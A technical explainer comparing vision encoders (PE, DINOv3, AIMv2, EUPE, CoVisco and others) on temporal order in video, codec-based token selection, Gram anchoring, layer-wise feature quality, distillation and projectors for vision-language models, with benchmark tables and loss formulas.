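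Suppose an encoder gives the same embedding to a clip of a door opening and a clip of a door closing, and that embedding has a similarity of 0.31 to "opening a door" and 0.29 to "closing a door". A zero-shot classifier will answer "opening" for both clips and get one right. Training on more videos can change the answer, but it will always be the same for both clips, and no contrastive loss can fully align one vector with two opposite captions.

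Clips of opposite actions are a little easier to tell apart when neither is a reversed copy of the other, because they may differ in other ways. For example, a person leaving a room might open a door from the inside and close it from the outside. *Chirality in Action* (2025) tests encoders on such everyday opposites, including folding and unfolding a cloth, and finds that averaging the frame features works noticeably worse than joining them end to end or weighting them by time. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) also uses a stricter test, Reversed in Time, which pairs a video of a woman opening a laptop with the same video reversed and captioned as closing it. The model has to pick the video that matches a given caption, but an encoder that averages the frame features gives both videos the same score.

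Concatenating PE's eight frame embeddings would preserve their order but produce a vector of 10,240 numbers, which could not be compared directly with PE's text embeddings of 1,280. Averaging keeps videos, images and texts in one space with almost no extra computation. Bolya and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which averaging beat more elaborate ways of pooling frames. Those results are weaker evidence for averaging if the tests, like Kinetics, seldom depend on frame order.

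### Giving a language model the frames in order

A vision-language model does not have to average a video's frames. In the released PLM, the language model receives up to 32 frames of 256 tokens each, or 8,192 tokens, one frame after another (Cho, Madotto and colleagues, *PerceptionLM*). Reversing the clip changes this sequence. The language model can compare a door's position in frames 3 and 4 to work out which way it is moving, even though PE encoded each frame separately.

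In 2025 there was little sign that models made good use of the order of video frames. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision on eight standard video question-answering benchmarks, then shuffled or reversed the frames. On several benchmarks, its accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. *ArrowGEV* (2026) describes a similar failure in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When asked to find when someone opens a door, the model also marked a segment of the reversed video, in which the door only closes.

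However, shuffling can leave accuracy unchanged either because the model ignores order or because the questions don't depend on it. Xue and colleagues found both. They also tested three models on videos played forwards and backwards, using a partly different group of eight benchmarks. The direction of play clearly affected answers on TVBench, Vinoground and TempCompass, but had much less effect on others, such as NExT-QA.

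*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that do need frame order. One of its tests, TOMATO, includes questions such as whether a toy car is speeding up or slowing down. Qwen3.5-9B answered 32.1 per cent of TOMATO questions correctly with the frames in order and 23.3 per cent with them shuffled. On TVBench the figures were 56.1 and 37.6 per cent. So the model uses frame order, but not well. On TOMATO's questions about speed and frequency it scored 15.7 per cent, below the 24.4 per cent expected from guessing.

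Luan and colleagues traced part of the problem to training data. A model learns to use the order of frames only if it can't get the answer without it. If clips that speed up are also shorter than clips that slow down, the model can learn to judge by length. They wrote a program to generate 4,000 clips, many of them in pairs that have opposite labels and are statistically each other's reversal. Within these pairs, any set of frames is equally likely under either label, so a model that ignores order can do no better than always giving the more common label. That is right half the time if the two labels are equally common.

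They trained small additions to the language model on these clips and left the vision encoder and projector frozen. Accuracy on TOMATO rose by 21.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 13.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 17.3 for Molmo2-8B. Training on the same clips with shuffled frames changed accuracy by 4.3, −0.6 and 4.4 points, so most of the gain depended on frame order. On another test, all three models got worse at counting repeated movements, by 4.4 to 8.7 points. The researchers had chosen the kinds of motion in their clips with four benchmarks in mind, including TOMATO. On TimeBlind, a test of paired videos that they did not use in designing the clips, Qwen3.5-9B still rose from 25.0 to 42.7 per cent.

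The Molmo2 result is the most relevant to PE because Molmo2 also encodes every frame separately. Luan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its internal vectors to tell speeding up from slowing down. Before further training of the language model, the classifiers were right at most 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Afterwards they reached 86 per cent on the video tokens inside the language model, but stayed at 53 per cent on the frozen encoder's output. The encoder had supplied the positions of things in each frame, and the language model had learned to compute the motion from them. The Qwen models encoded the speed change but failed to use it in their answers. A classifier could read its direction from Qwen3.5's early layers 83 per cent of the time, but the model was right only 52 per cent of the time when forced to choose between the two answers.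 These tests used only 164 clips, with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

The captions that work well for PE's contrastive training do not seem to teach such skills. Cho and colleagues trained PLM on growing amounts of synthetic data and fitted a power law to its errors. On general questions about videos, the error scaled as computation to the power −0.15, so ten times the computation removed about 29 per cent of the errors. On seven harder tests of fine-grained activity, timing and long videos, the exponent was −0.03, so ten times the computation removed about 7 per cent. The team responded by collecting 2.4 million question-and-answer pairs checked by people, many about the direction of a movement or the number of repetitions.

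### Spending tokens where something changes

More frames also produce more tokens. A video of 256 frames at 448 pixels produces about 262,000 patches, and many of them show a wall or sky that has not changed since the previous frame. Most systems save tokens by skipping frames, so they may miss brief events.

Video files already record what changes between frames. H.265, a common codec (a program that compresses video), stores an occasional complete frame, called an I-frame. For the predicted frames (P-frames) in between, it stores motion vectors, which give the position each block of pixels moved from, and a residual, which corrects the errors left by that prediction. *RESUME* (2026) traces the use of these signals for recognising actions back to 2018. Some recent systems, such as CoPE-VideoLM, turn the motion vectors and residuals into tokens.

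*OneVision-Encoder* (2026) uses the motion and residual data in compressed video only to decide which patches to encode. In its training setup, a 64-frame clip has two I-frames, and the encoder takes all 256 patches of each. For the 62 P-frames, it adds up the motion and residual energy inside each patch and keeps the 1,536 highest-scoring patches, about 25 per frame. This gives 2,048 patches in total, 87.5 per cent fewer than the full 16,384. A rotary position embedding records each patch's original time, row and column, and attention runs across the whole clip, so this encoder, unlike PE's average, can represent the order of frames.

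The saving is relative to encoding all 64 frames, which few systems do. Eight complete frames also make 2,048 patches, so a fairer comparison is between eight whole frames and the changing parts of 64, with the same number of tokens for each. The table makes this comparison with about 10,000 tokens in each case, because its frames are larger. It also includes CoVisco, an encoder Baidu published on 1 October 2026. All the systems use the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, and the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

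| Test | OneVision, 8 whole frames | OneVision, codec patches from 64 frames | CoVisco, codec patches, 400 tokens | CoVisco, 64 whole frames, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 49.8 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| NExT-QA | 71.9 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| VideoMME | 49.3 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| Perception Test | 56.7 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| LongVideoBench | 45.5 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 47.3 |
| MLVU | 49.4 | 46.3 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
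| TOMATO | 21.8 | 22.2 | 25.1 | 25.5 |

Choosing patches by codec raised OneVision-Encoder's scores by 2.6 to 4.9 points on five tests but lowered its score by 3.1 points on MLVU, a test of long videos. The largest gain was on LongVideoBench, which also uses long videos, so length alone does not explain the loss. On TOMATO, the scores with and without codec selection were almost the same, and both were close to Qwen3.5-9B's score with its frames shuffled. The two systems use different language models, but an encoder that can represent frame order evidently does not ensure that the whole system uses it.

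The gains from codec selection are clearest when the answer depends on motion. In Diving-48, the task is to identify which of 48 kinds of dive a clip shows, and the kinds differ mainly in their somersaults and twists. With 2,048 patches and a small classifier trained on the frozen features, codec selection scored 67.2 per cent and whole frames scored 57.6 per cent. On Kinetics-400, codec selection scored 84.4 per cent and whole frames scored 84.3 per cent.

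Microsoft's *Mage-VL* (2026), a vision-language model whose encoder also uses the video codec to select patches, repeats the Diving-48 comparison with 4,096 patches. OneVision-Encoder leads SigLIP 2 by 3.0 points here, compared with 12.7 in its own paper with the same number of patches, mainly because SigLIP 2 scores higher in Microsoft's test. The advantage of codec patches over whole frames shrinks less, from 6.2 points to 4.5. Microsoft's own encoder gained 3.7 points on Diving-48 from codec selection but almost nothing on four other video tests. Microsoft reports that the full system runs up to 3.5 times as fast as with evenly sampled frames.

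*CoVisco* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tokens a second time, after encoding. It divides a video into four segments and gives each 100 extra tokens, called abstract tokens. In half of the encoder's layers, tokens attend only within their own segment. In the other half they can also attend to the abstract tokens of every segment, which is the only way information passes between segments. The language model can then take just the 400 abstract tokens, instead of the 10,368 that OneVision-Encoder passes on. With 96 per cent fewer tokens, CoVisco scored higher than OneVision-Encoder on three of the seven tests and lower on four.

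The codec contributed little to that result. CoVisco did slightly better with 64 whole frames than with codec input on six of the seven tests, although its encoder processed about 16,400 patches instead of about 10,400. Codec input was ahead only on LongVideoBench, where its lead grew from 0.7 to 2.1 points when Liu and colleagues used 256 frames.

Abstract tokens are much better at summarising events than at preserving printed text. On questions about scanned documents, CoVisco scored 20.5 per cent with the abstract tokens alone and 75.5 per cent when the language model also received every patch token. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small selector that ranks the patch tokens, so that a developer can give the language model as many as the task needs. Adding a fifth of them raised the document score to 64.0 per cent and, with whole-frame video input, the LongVideoBench score from 47.3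 to 52.7.

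## Keeping local detail, and where in the network it is found

Detection, depth estimation, segmentation, tracking and reading a scanned page all depend on good patch tokens, because the answer varies from place to place in the image. Segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road or sky. Tracking starts from an object's outline in the first frame of a video and finds the same object in later frames.

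Researchers usually test patch tokens by freezing the encoder and adding as little as possible on top. For segmentation they train one matrix that turns each patch token into a score for every class. It handles each token separately, so it cannot correct a token on a cat's ear that mostly describes a sofa. For tracking they often train nothing and instead compare patch tokens across frames, copying each label to the patches with the most similar tokens.

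*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on the largest PE-core model and on DINOv2. With a simple classifier on frozen features, PE-core labelled 89.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, slightly more than DINOv2's 87.3 per cent. DINOv2 did much better on the two tasks that need local detail. On ADE20k, a segmentation test with 150 classes and a top score of 100, it scored 49.5 and PE-core scored 38.9. On SPair, where the task is to find the same part (a beak, for example) in photographs of two different birds, it found 56.1 per cent of the points and PE-core found 23.1 per cent.

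### Training on images alone

Meta's DINO encoders are self-supervised, so their training targets come from the images themselves. Training uses two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher. It updates the student's weights, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

For each image, the program cuts out two large crops and eight small ones. The teacher processes the large crops and the student processes all ten. Both networks turn a crop into probabilities over a long list of categories, 256,000 of them in DINOv3. Nobody names these categories, and they take shape during training. The loss for a pair of crops is:

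L = − Σₖ tₖ log sₖ

Here *tₖ* is the probability the teacher gives to category *k* for one crop, and *sₖ* is the probability the student gives to the same category for another crop of the same image. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the student's crop shows only a dog's ear and the teacher's shows the whole dog, the student has to learn to associate that kind of ear with that kind of dog.

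Another loss works patch by patch. The program hides some patches from the student, which must match the teacher's output for each of them. It can do this only by working out from the surroundings what lies at that position. DINOv3's main training phase adds the two losses together, along with a small term that spreads the embeddings in a batch apart:

L = L(image) + L(patch) + 0.1 L(spread)

Training on crops may also explain why DINOv2 did so badly on charts and documents. Two crops of one page rarely contain the same words, so a model can match them by recognising a printed page without encoding what is written on it.

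DINOv2, from 2023, has 1.1 billion parameters. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters, mostly on 1.7 billion images selected from 17 billion in public Instagram posts. Over a million training steps, classification accuracy kept rising, but segmentation performance began to decline after about 200,000 steps and fell below its early level. DINOv2 had shown a milder form of this problem. At 200,000 steps, a patch's token resembled only the tokens of related patches, but by 600,000 steps it also resembled many unrelated ones. Over the same period, the patch tokens grew more similar to the class token.

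### Gram anchoring

The team's remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to what it was early in training. Take an image with *P* patches, scale each token to length 1 and stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix *X*. The product *X Xᵀ*, called a Gram matrix, is then a *P* by *P* table of the cosine similarity between every patch and every other. The added loss is:

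L(Gram) = ‖ X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ ‖²

The subscript *S* marks the student and *G* marks the Gram teacher, a copy of the model from earlier in training. The bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

Suppose an image has three patches, two on a cat and one on a sofa. In the early model, the cat patches have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the sofa patch. Later in training, their similarity to each other is still 0.9, but their similarities to the sofa patch have risen to 0.7 and 0.6. These differences of 0.5 and 0.4 each appear twice in the table of pairwise similarities, so the loss, which sums the squared differences, is 2 × (0.25 + 0.16) = 0.82. Training then pushes the sofa token away from the cat tokens.

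The loss allows the tokens to change. If training rotated all three vectors together, their similarities would stay the same, and so would the loss. The encoder can therefore keep learning new features as long as patches that were similar to each other remain similar.

Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The score on ADE20k rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when they gave the Gram teacher images at twice the resolution and shrank its output to fit the student's grid. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2 to 88.0 per cent. A Gram teacher from step 100,000 worked about as well as one from step 200,000, but one from step 1,000,000 made results worse because its patch similarities had already degraded.

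The finished DINOv3 model scored 55.9 on ADE20k. It has more than three times as many parameters as the largest PE-core, but size does not explain its lead on this test. The team also distilled the model, training smaller encoders to reproduce its outputs. At about 300 million parameters, the distilled DINOv3 scored 54.9 and PE-core scored 39.7.

Other groups have since used or tested Gram anchoring. *HERO* (2026), which describes an encoder for microscope images of tumours, adds the Gram loss for a final 20,000 steps and likewise takes its anchor from step 200,000. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports more mixed effects from a variant whose reference is a DINO model. In a mid-sized encoder, the variant made it much easier to match the same point across images but caused little consistent change in how well the tokens preserved a patch's appearance. In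 a larger encoder, the deep layers preserved appearance better, but matching did not consistently improve. Gram anchoring constrains similarities within one image, which doesn't guarantee that the same point will have similar tokens in two images.

### Training by predicting captions

Some later encoders are trained to predict captions word by word, a method CLIP's developers had given up. Apple's AIMv2 attaches a decoder to the encoder and trains the pair to predict the image's pixels and the caption's words, one piece after another.

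The decoder predicts the caption from the encoder's tokens for the whole image. When it gets a word wrong, the gradient flows back through the tokens it used, so those tokens come to encode details that captions mention. This suits an encoder for a vision-language model, in which a language model does much the same job as the decoder. However, the decoder can use all the tokens, so the caption loss does not require the word "red" to depend on the token at the red object's position.

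AIMv2's scores fit this account. Bolya and colleagues connected frozen encoders to the language model Qwen 2.5 and averaged the results on four sets of questions about photographs. The 2.7-billion-parameter AIMv2 model scored 77.9 and DINOv2 scored 61.0. On ADE20k, with only a linear layer on top of the encoder's last layer, AIMv2 scored 31.9 and DINOv2 scored 48.4.

### PE, layer by layer

These results support the common view that contrastive training suits classification, captioning suits language models and self-supervision suits spatial tasks. Bolya and colleagues tested this view by comparing PE-core, AIMv2 and DINOv2 on every task, using frozen features from each layer in turn, not just the last.

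For classification they trained a small attention block on the features. For language tasks, including grounding (finding the object that a phrase describes), they trained a projector and fine-tuned a language model. They trained a decoder suited to each task for detection and depth, but none for tracking. All three encoders supplied a 32 by 32 grid of tokens.

AIMv2 was best on visual questions and DINOv2 was strong on spatial tasks, as the common view predicts. But PE-core's middle layers came close to or beat both encoders on most tasks. Its performance dropped towards the end of the network, and its last layer was very poor at grounding. The other two encoders showed a similar pattern on the tasks furthest from their training. AIMv2 peaked early in the network on tracking and detection, and DINOv2 did so on visual questions.

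Bolya and colleagues' plots rescale each task so that the best and worst results span the full range, which hides how large the gaps are. Their table of spatial results gives the actual scores. Depth is measured by error, so lower is better. The last row is PE-spatial, the version the team later tuned for these tasks.

| Encoder | Tracking: best layer | Tracking: last layer | ADE20k: best layer | ADE20k: last layer | Depth error: best layer | Depth error: last layer |
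|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core | 56.8 (layer 32 of 50) | 42.8 | 41.5 (layer 44) | 38.6 | 0.249 (layer 39) | 0.309 |
| DINOv2 | 58.5 (layer 40 of 40) | 58.5 | 48.7 (layer 37) | 48.4 | 0.279 (layer 27) | 0.290 |
| AIMv2 | 54.7 (layer 13 of 24) | 29.3 | 41.6 (layer 20) | 31.9 | 0.311 (layer 16) | 0.326 |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.5 (layer 32 of 40) | 38.8 | 42.1 (layer 34) | 41.3 | 0.302 (layer 34) | 0.324 |
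| PE-spatial | 61.5 (layer 50 of 50) | 61.5 | 49.3 (layer 49) | 48.9 | 0.262 (layer 46) | 0.275 |

PE-core's best layer beat DINOv2 on depth, roughly equalled it on detection, and nearly matched it on tracking. It was 7.2 points behind on segmentation, so the claim that middle layers rival DINOv2 does not hold for every spatial task.

The claim about language tasks is well supported. With each encoder's best layer connected to Llama 3.1, PE-core averaged 73.3 on the questions about photographs and AIMv2 averaged 73.0. With Qwen 2.5, AIMv2 averaged 77.9 and PE-core 75.2. Even for language, PE-core's last layer was not the best in most of the tests, and its best layer for visual questions was the 47th.

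### Why the last layers do worse

Bolya and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention weights. Up to layer 32, each token draws mainly on nearby tokens. At layer 33, a few background tokens suddenly become what the researchers call global tokens, and every other token starts to draw on them. The researchers interpret layers 33 to 50 as a decoder that gathers information about the whole image for the global embedding. Contrastive training scores only that embedding, so it does not push the last layers to keep each token tied to its place in the image.

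This explains why different tasks peak at different depths. The tracking test compares tokens directly, so it works best at layer 32, just before the global tokens appear. Detection and depth estimation peak at around layer 40 because their trained decoders can use information about the whole scene.

Other researchers had found global tokens in many kinds of large vision transformers before they were seen in PE. DINOv3's patch tokens also became more similar to the class token, but this change built up over training steps, and Siméoni and colleagues say it differs from the background outliers described in earlier work.

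More evidence comes from PE's training recipe. Bolya and colleagues took the 24-layer models from their test of successive changes to CLIP and measured how well the frozen features of the even-numbered layers supported object detection on COCO. Their measure was average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false boxes, and is averaged over ten thresholds for how closely a box must fit. All the changes together raised the best layer's AP by almost 10 points, but the last layer stopped improving after the first change, progressive resolution.

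Changes that helped classification did not always help detection. Doubling the batch size and switching to the LAMB optimiser raised ImageNet accuracy, but neither improved detection. Both help the model fit the contrastive loss, and past a certain point a better fit may not produce better general features. Progressive resolution and data augmentation both improved detection considerably, although progressive resolution had left classification accuracy about the same. Bolya and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble keeping its global tokens in fixed places when the grid keeps changing size, so it learns to depend on them less, but they did not test this directly.

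The recipe also affected how detection scaled with model size. With the original CLIP recipe, the best layer's detection score levelled off at about 300 million parameters. With the new recipe it was still rising at 1.9 billion, although the largest model was trained on a different schedule. The last layer's score stagnated with both recipes, so anyone testing only that layer would have concluded that contrastive training does not scale for detection.

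### Moving the detail to the end of the network

No single layer of PE-core is best for every spatial task. Reading features from layer 40, for example, would not suit tracking, which needs layer 32. Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned PE-core so that its last layer combined the strengths of both layers. They call this method spatial alignment, and it uses two teachers.

One teacher is a frozen copy of PE-core. Training pushes the student's last layer towards the teacher's layer 41, where performance on many tasks is near its peak. This preserves knowledge of what things are. To make the task harder, training also hides 75 per cent of the patches and skips parts of the network at random.

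The other teacher is SAM 2.1, a Meta model that outlines the object at any point a user selects. Its internal features also have global tokens, so Bolya and colleagues used its outlines instead. They gave SAM a 32 by 32 grid of points, and for each point it returned a map of how strongly each pixel belongs to the object there. Stacking the maps gives every location 1,024 numbers, one per point. Two locations on the same cat get nearly the same numbers, while a location on the sofa next to it gets different ones.

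The training then compares tables of similarities, much as Gram anchoring does. Each table holds the cosine similarity between every pair of locations, one computed from SAM's stacked maps and the other from the student's tokens, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the two. DINOv3 uses an earlier version of the same model as its reference, whereas PE uses SAM, which had learned from human-made outlines.

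Neither teacher was enough alone. Aligning to layer 41 worked well for detection, depth and segmentation but not for tracking. Aligning to SAM raised tracking but lowered the last layer's scores on the other tasks, because SAM's maps contain little about what an object is, so two cats in one picture get dissimilar features. With both teachers, the last layer's tracking score rose from 42.8 to 61.5 and its ADE20k score from 38.6 to 48.9. Its depth error fell from 0.309 to 0.275, still higher than the 0.249 of PE-core's own layer 39.

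Bolya and colleagues then fine-tuned PE-spatial with a simple detector, using one additional set of detection images, and reached 66.0 AP on COCO. They present this as matching the best existing systems, the closest of which had 65.9. Siméoni and colleagues list 66.0 as the score with test-time augmentation, which combines results from several versions of each image. With one pass, PE-spatial scored 65.3 and its closest rival 65.4. A DINOv3 system scored 65.6 with one pass and 66.1 with augmentation, even though its encoder stayed frozen and only a 100-million-parameter detector was trained. These differences are too small to rank the systems.

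The controlled comparison is more informative about the encoders because they all used the same detector. After fine-tuning all the weights, PE-spatial scored 57.8 on COCO, DINOv2 57.2 and PE-core 57.0. Fine-tuning corrects PE-core's last layers, so its disadvantage nearly disappears. PE-spatial had a clearer lead on LVIS, a test with many more classes, where it scored 54.2 against 51.9 for PE-core and 51.5 for DINOv2.

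Siméoni and colleagues tested tracking at three image sizes, and PE-spatial beat DINOv2 at all but the largest. PE-spatial scored 68.4 to DINOv2's 63.9 at the smallest size, and 74.5 to 73.6 at the middle size. At the largest, PE-spatial fell to 70.5, while DINOv2 rose to 76.6 and DINOv3 reached 83.3. Bolya and colleagues had aligned PE-spatial only at 448 pixels, which may be why its tokens deteriorate on larger images.

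### One student with several teachers

Distillation from several specialists is another way to combine their strengths. A student model learns to reproduce each specialist's output on unlabelled images. Nvidia's RADIO models learned this way from CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM. Siméoni and colleagues reported that the large version of RADIOv2.5 scored 53.0 on ADE20k, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2 and 49.3 for PE-spatial, and reached 88.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet classification.

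Small encoders have less room for so many kinds of knowledge, but they matter because large ones are slow on a phone. On an iPhone 15 Pro's main processor, an encoder with 300 million parameters takes almost a second to process a 512-pixel image, and one with 86 million takes about 0.3 seconds. These timings come from *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (Zhu, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which presents EUPE, a family of encoders designed at Meta for such devices. The method first combines the specialist encoders in one large model, then distils that model into small ones.

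In the first stage, a model with 1.9 billion parameters learns from three teachers: PE-core, PE-lang and a DINOv3 with 840 million parameters. In the second, the small student learns from this intermediate model on 256-pixel images for 390,000 steps. In the third, the student trains for another 100,000 steps while it and the teacher each receive the image at a size drawn at random from 256, 384 and 512 pixels. None of the stages uses captions or labels.

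All three stages use the same loss. Small networks called adapter heads convert the student's class token and patch tokens into the format of teacher *i*, giving *cᵢ* and *pᵢ*. If *c̄ᵢ* and *p̄ᵢ* are the teacher's own tokens, the loss for that teacher is:

Lᵢ = D(cᵢ, c̄ᵢ) + 0.9 D(pᵢ, p̄ᵢ) + 0.1 H(pᵢ, p̄ᵢ)

*D* is a loss based on cosine similarity, so it depends only on the direction of the vectors. *H*, the smooth L1 loss, also penalises differences in size. It grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for large ones, so a few extreme values do not dominate. The total loss is the sum over the teachers, and there is only one teacher after the first stage.

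The teachers' outputs have very different scales, so without a correction the teacher with the largest numbers would dominate the sum. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the mean from each teacher's output and divide by its standard deviation, measuring both once before training.

The table compares encoders of about 86 million parameters. TextVQA tests reading words in photographs, and GQA tests answering general questions about photographs. For both, the team trained a language model with each frozen encoder. The SPair scores use a different protocol from the one in Siméoni and colleagues' paper.

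| Test | EUPE | PE-core | SigLIP 2 | DINOv3 | RADIOv2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 79.7 | 78.4 | 78.2 | – | 74.6 |
| TextVQA | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| GQA | 67.3 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| SPair | 51.3 | 25.9 | 32.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| ADE20k | 52.4 | 37.4 | 41.6 | 51.8 | 49.0 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.391 | 0.641 | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.435 |

EUPE is first or close to first on every row, and none of the specialists is. It also beats RADIOv2.5 on every row, but EUPE learned from DINOv3 and RADIOv2.5 from the older DINOv2, so a better teacher may account for part of the difference.

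The evidence that the intermediate model is the key is weaker than Zhu and colleagues suggest. A student that learned directly from the three teachers at 256 pixels scored 46.8 on TextVQA and 41.9 on the ADE20k segmentation test. Adding the intermediate model raised these scores to 48.3 and 43.3, and then adding the stage with varied image sizes raised them to 50.4 and 52.4. Most of the improvement in segmentation came from the varied sizes, probably because the segmentation test uses 512-pixel images and the earlier students had trained only on 256-pixel ones. The comparison does not include a student that learned directly from the three teachers at varied sizes, which would have isolated the contribution of the intermediate model.

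Adding more teachers did not always help. When Zhu and colleagues trained the intermediate model on PE-core and DINOv3 alone, it scored 56.2 on TextVQA. Adding SigLIP 2 as a third teacher lowered the score to 53.2, and they suspect that two contrastive encoders in one group interfere with each other. Adding PE-lang instead raised the score to 58.6, but it also increased the depth error from 0.332 to 0.390.

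A larger intermediate model did not help either. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1.9-billion version on most tests, but the small student trained from it fell from 50.4 to 48.5 on TextVQA. The size gap between teacher and student may have been too wide.

### Whether one objective is enough

Bolya and colleagues argue that contrastive training alone, if done well, can produce strong features for all these tasks. Zhu and colleagues write that a single encoder "usually excels in one or two task domains". Both teams work at Meta, as does the DINOv3 team, so commercial rivalry between companies does not explain the disagreement.

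The two studies partly measured different things. Zhu and colleagues tested each encoder's normal output, and on that measure PE-core is clearly a specialist. Bolya and colleagues examined every layer and found that the encoder had learned much more from contrastive training than its last layer showed. Choosing a better layer closed nearly all of PE-core's gap to DINOv2 in tracking but less than a third of the gap in segmentation, so even in their own results contrastive training alone did not match DINOv2 on both tasks.

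Making the hidden features usable also took more than one training objective. PE-lang needed training with a language model and PE-spatial needed SAM, and each improved on some tasks but got worse on others. At 86 million parameters, PE-spatial scored higher than PE-core on ADE20k (45.5 vs. 37.4) but lower on TextVQA (42.8 vs. 50.8).

EUPE shows that a single set of weights can serve all three kinds of task. It leaves open whether a single objective could do the same, because its teachers' training had already combined contrastive, self-supervised and language-model objectives. The trade-off also remains in very small models. At 21 million parameters, EUPE nearly equalled DINOv3 on ADE20k (46.6 against 46.9) but scored 44.1 on TextVQA against PE-core's 47.0. An early experiment with direct distillation points to the same trade-off. When Zhu and colleagues left out the loss on DINOv3's patch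 tokens, the student's TextVQA score rose from 50.9 to 51.8 and its ADE20k score fell from 31.9 to 28.7. Doubling the weight of that loss lowered the TextVQA score to 50.1 and raised the ADE20k score to 32.9.

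## Connecting the encoder to a language model

Most vision-language models join two separately trained networks, a vision encoder and a language model. The language model turns each word or piece of a word in a question into a vector of fixed length, and it can process any other input given as vectors of that length. The projector converts the encoder's patch tokens into such vectors.

### From patch tokens to an answer

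The simplest projector multiplies every patch token *v* by one matrix, giving *h = W v*. Many systems use a small two-layer network instead, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron):

h = W₂ φ( W₁ v )

φ is a non-linear function applied to each number separately. Without it, multiplying by the two matrices would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

The language model takes the converted image tokens as input along with the words of the question and generates the answer word by word. In Gemma 3, the SigLIP encoder turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patch tokens. Averaging each four-by-four block of tokens reduces them to 256, and a single matrix converts these to the language model's width, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

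Training often has two stages. A new projector starts with random weights, so at first its output is noise. Developers therefore train the projector alone until its output is usable, then train it together with the language model. In their comparison of encoders, Bolya and colleagues used one million image-text pairs for the first stage and 2.6 million questions, captions and object-finding examples for the second. The loss is usually the same as for ordinary text, the negative log probability that the model assigns to each correct next word.

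Developers disagree about whether to train the encoder as well. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a Google report, describes the published evidence for VLMs as mixed. Google found that training Gemma 4's vision encoder along with the rest of EmbeddingGemma 2 greatly improved results on tasks involving images, but EmbeddingGemma 2 produces embeddings, not answers.

### Resolution, tokens and small print

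Bolya and colleagues ran PE-lang, the version of PE tuned for language models, at three image sizes with the same language model, Llama 3.1. PE-lang's native image size is 448 pixels, and they adapted it to the smaller sizes without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | 224 pixels, 256 tokens | 336 pixels, 576 tokens | 448 pixels, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 47.1 | 73.6 | 84.4 |
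| InfographicVQA | 32.2 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| TextVQA (words in photographs) | 55.1 | 68.5 | 75.2 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 86.8 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| OK-VQA (photographs and general knowledge) | 65.3 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

The largest size adds 37 points on scanned documents but none on OK-VQA. A developer whose users ask only about everyday photographs could use three quarters fewer image tokens with little loss of accuracy. This would considerably reduce computation, because the language model's attention would process one-sixteenth as many pairs of image tokens.

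Each step in the table changes both the number of pixels and the number of tokens. Gemma 3 separates the two by giving the encoder a large image and then averaging its output into fewer tokens. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists five limits on the number of image tokens, from 70 to 1,120, so that the same model can handle both light and demanding uses.

Tiling, by contrast, uses more tokens for each image. PLM, Meta's VLM built on PE, splits an image into up to 36 tiles. If each tile takes 256 tokens, as each of PLM's video frames does, one image can add 9,216 tokens to the language model's input.

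### Tuning PE inside a language model

To make PE-lang, Bolya and colleagues connected PE-core to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 through a projector. They warmed up the projector on one million image-text pairs, trained the whole system on 70 million examples of photographs, documents and videos, and then extracted the encoder.

They chose the settings in smaller runs on 20 million examples. The average in the table is the mean of the other four columns. One of these is CIDEr, a caption score that can exceed 100, so the average is useful only for comparing rows. The language model has 3 billion parameters and stays frozen except in rows marked otherwise.

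| Setting | Average | Documents | Captions (CIDEr) | Photographs | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 41, MLP projector | 76.9 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| Layer 47, MLP projector | 78.1 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| Layer 50 (the last), MLP projector | 75.9 | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| Layer 47, linear projector | 77.2 | 64.5 | 114.1 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| Layer 47, MLP, 1-billion language model | 76.5 | 60.7 | 115.1 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
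| Layer 47, MLP, regularised encoder | 79.9 | 69.0 | 117.5 | 77.4 | 55.6 |
| The same, language model trained too | 80.1 | 68.7 | 118.3 | 77.0 | 56.3 |

Layer 47 beats the last layer by 2.2 points on average, and almost all of that gain comes from documents. The last layer is slightly better for captions, which fits its role of gathering information about the whole image. In object detection, fine-tuning nearly closed the gap between PE-core's last layers and its earlier ones. Here, however, a 9.3-point gap on documents remained after joint training on 20 million examples, so the team discarded the last three layers.

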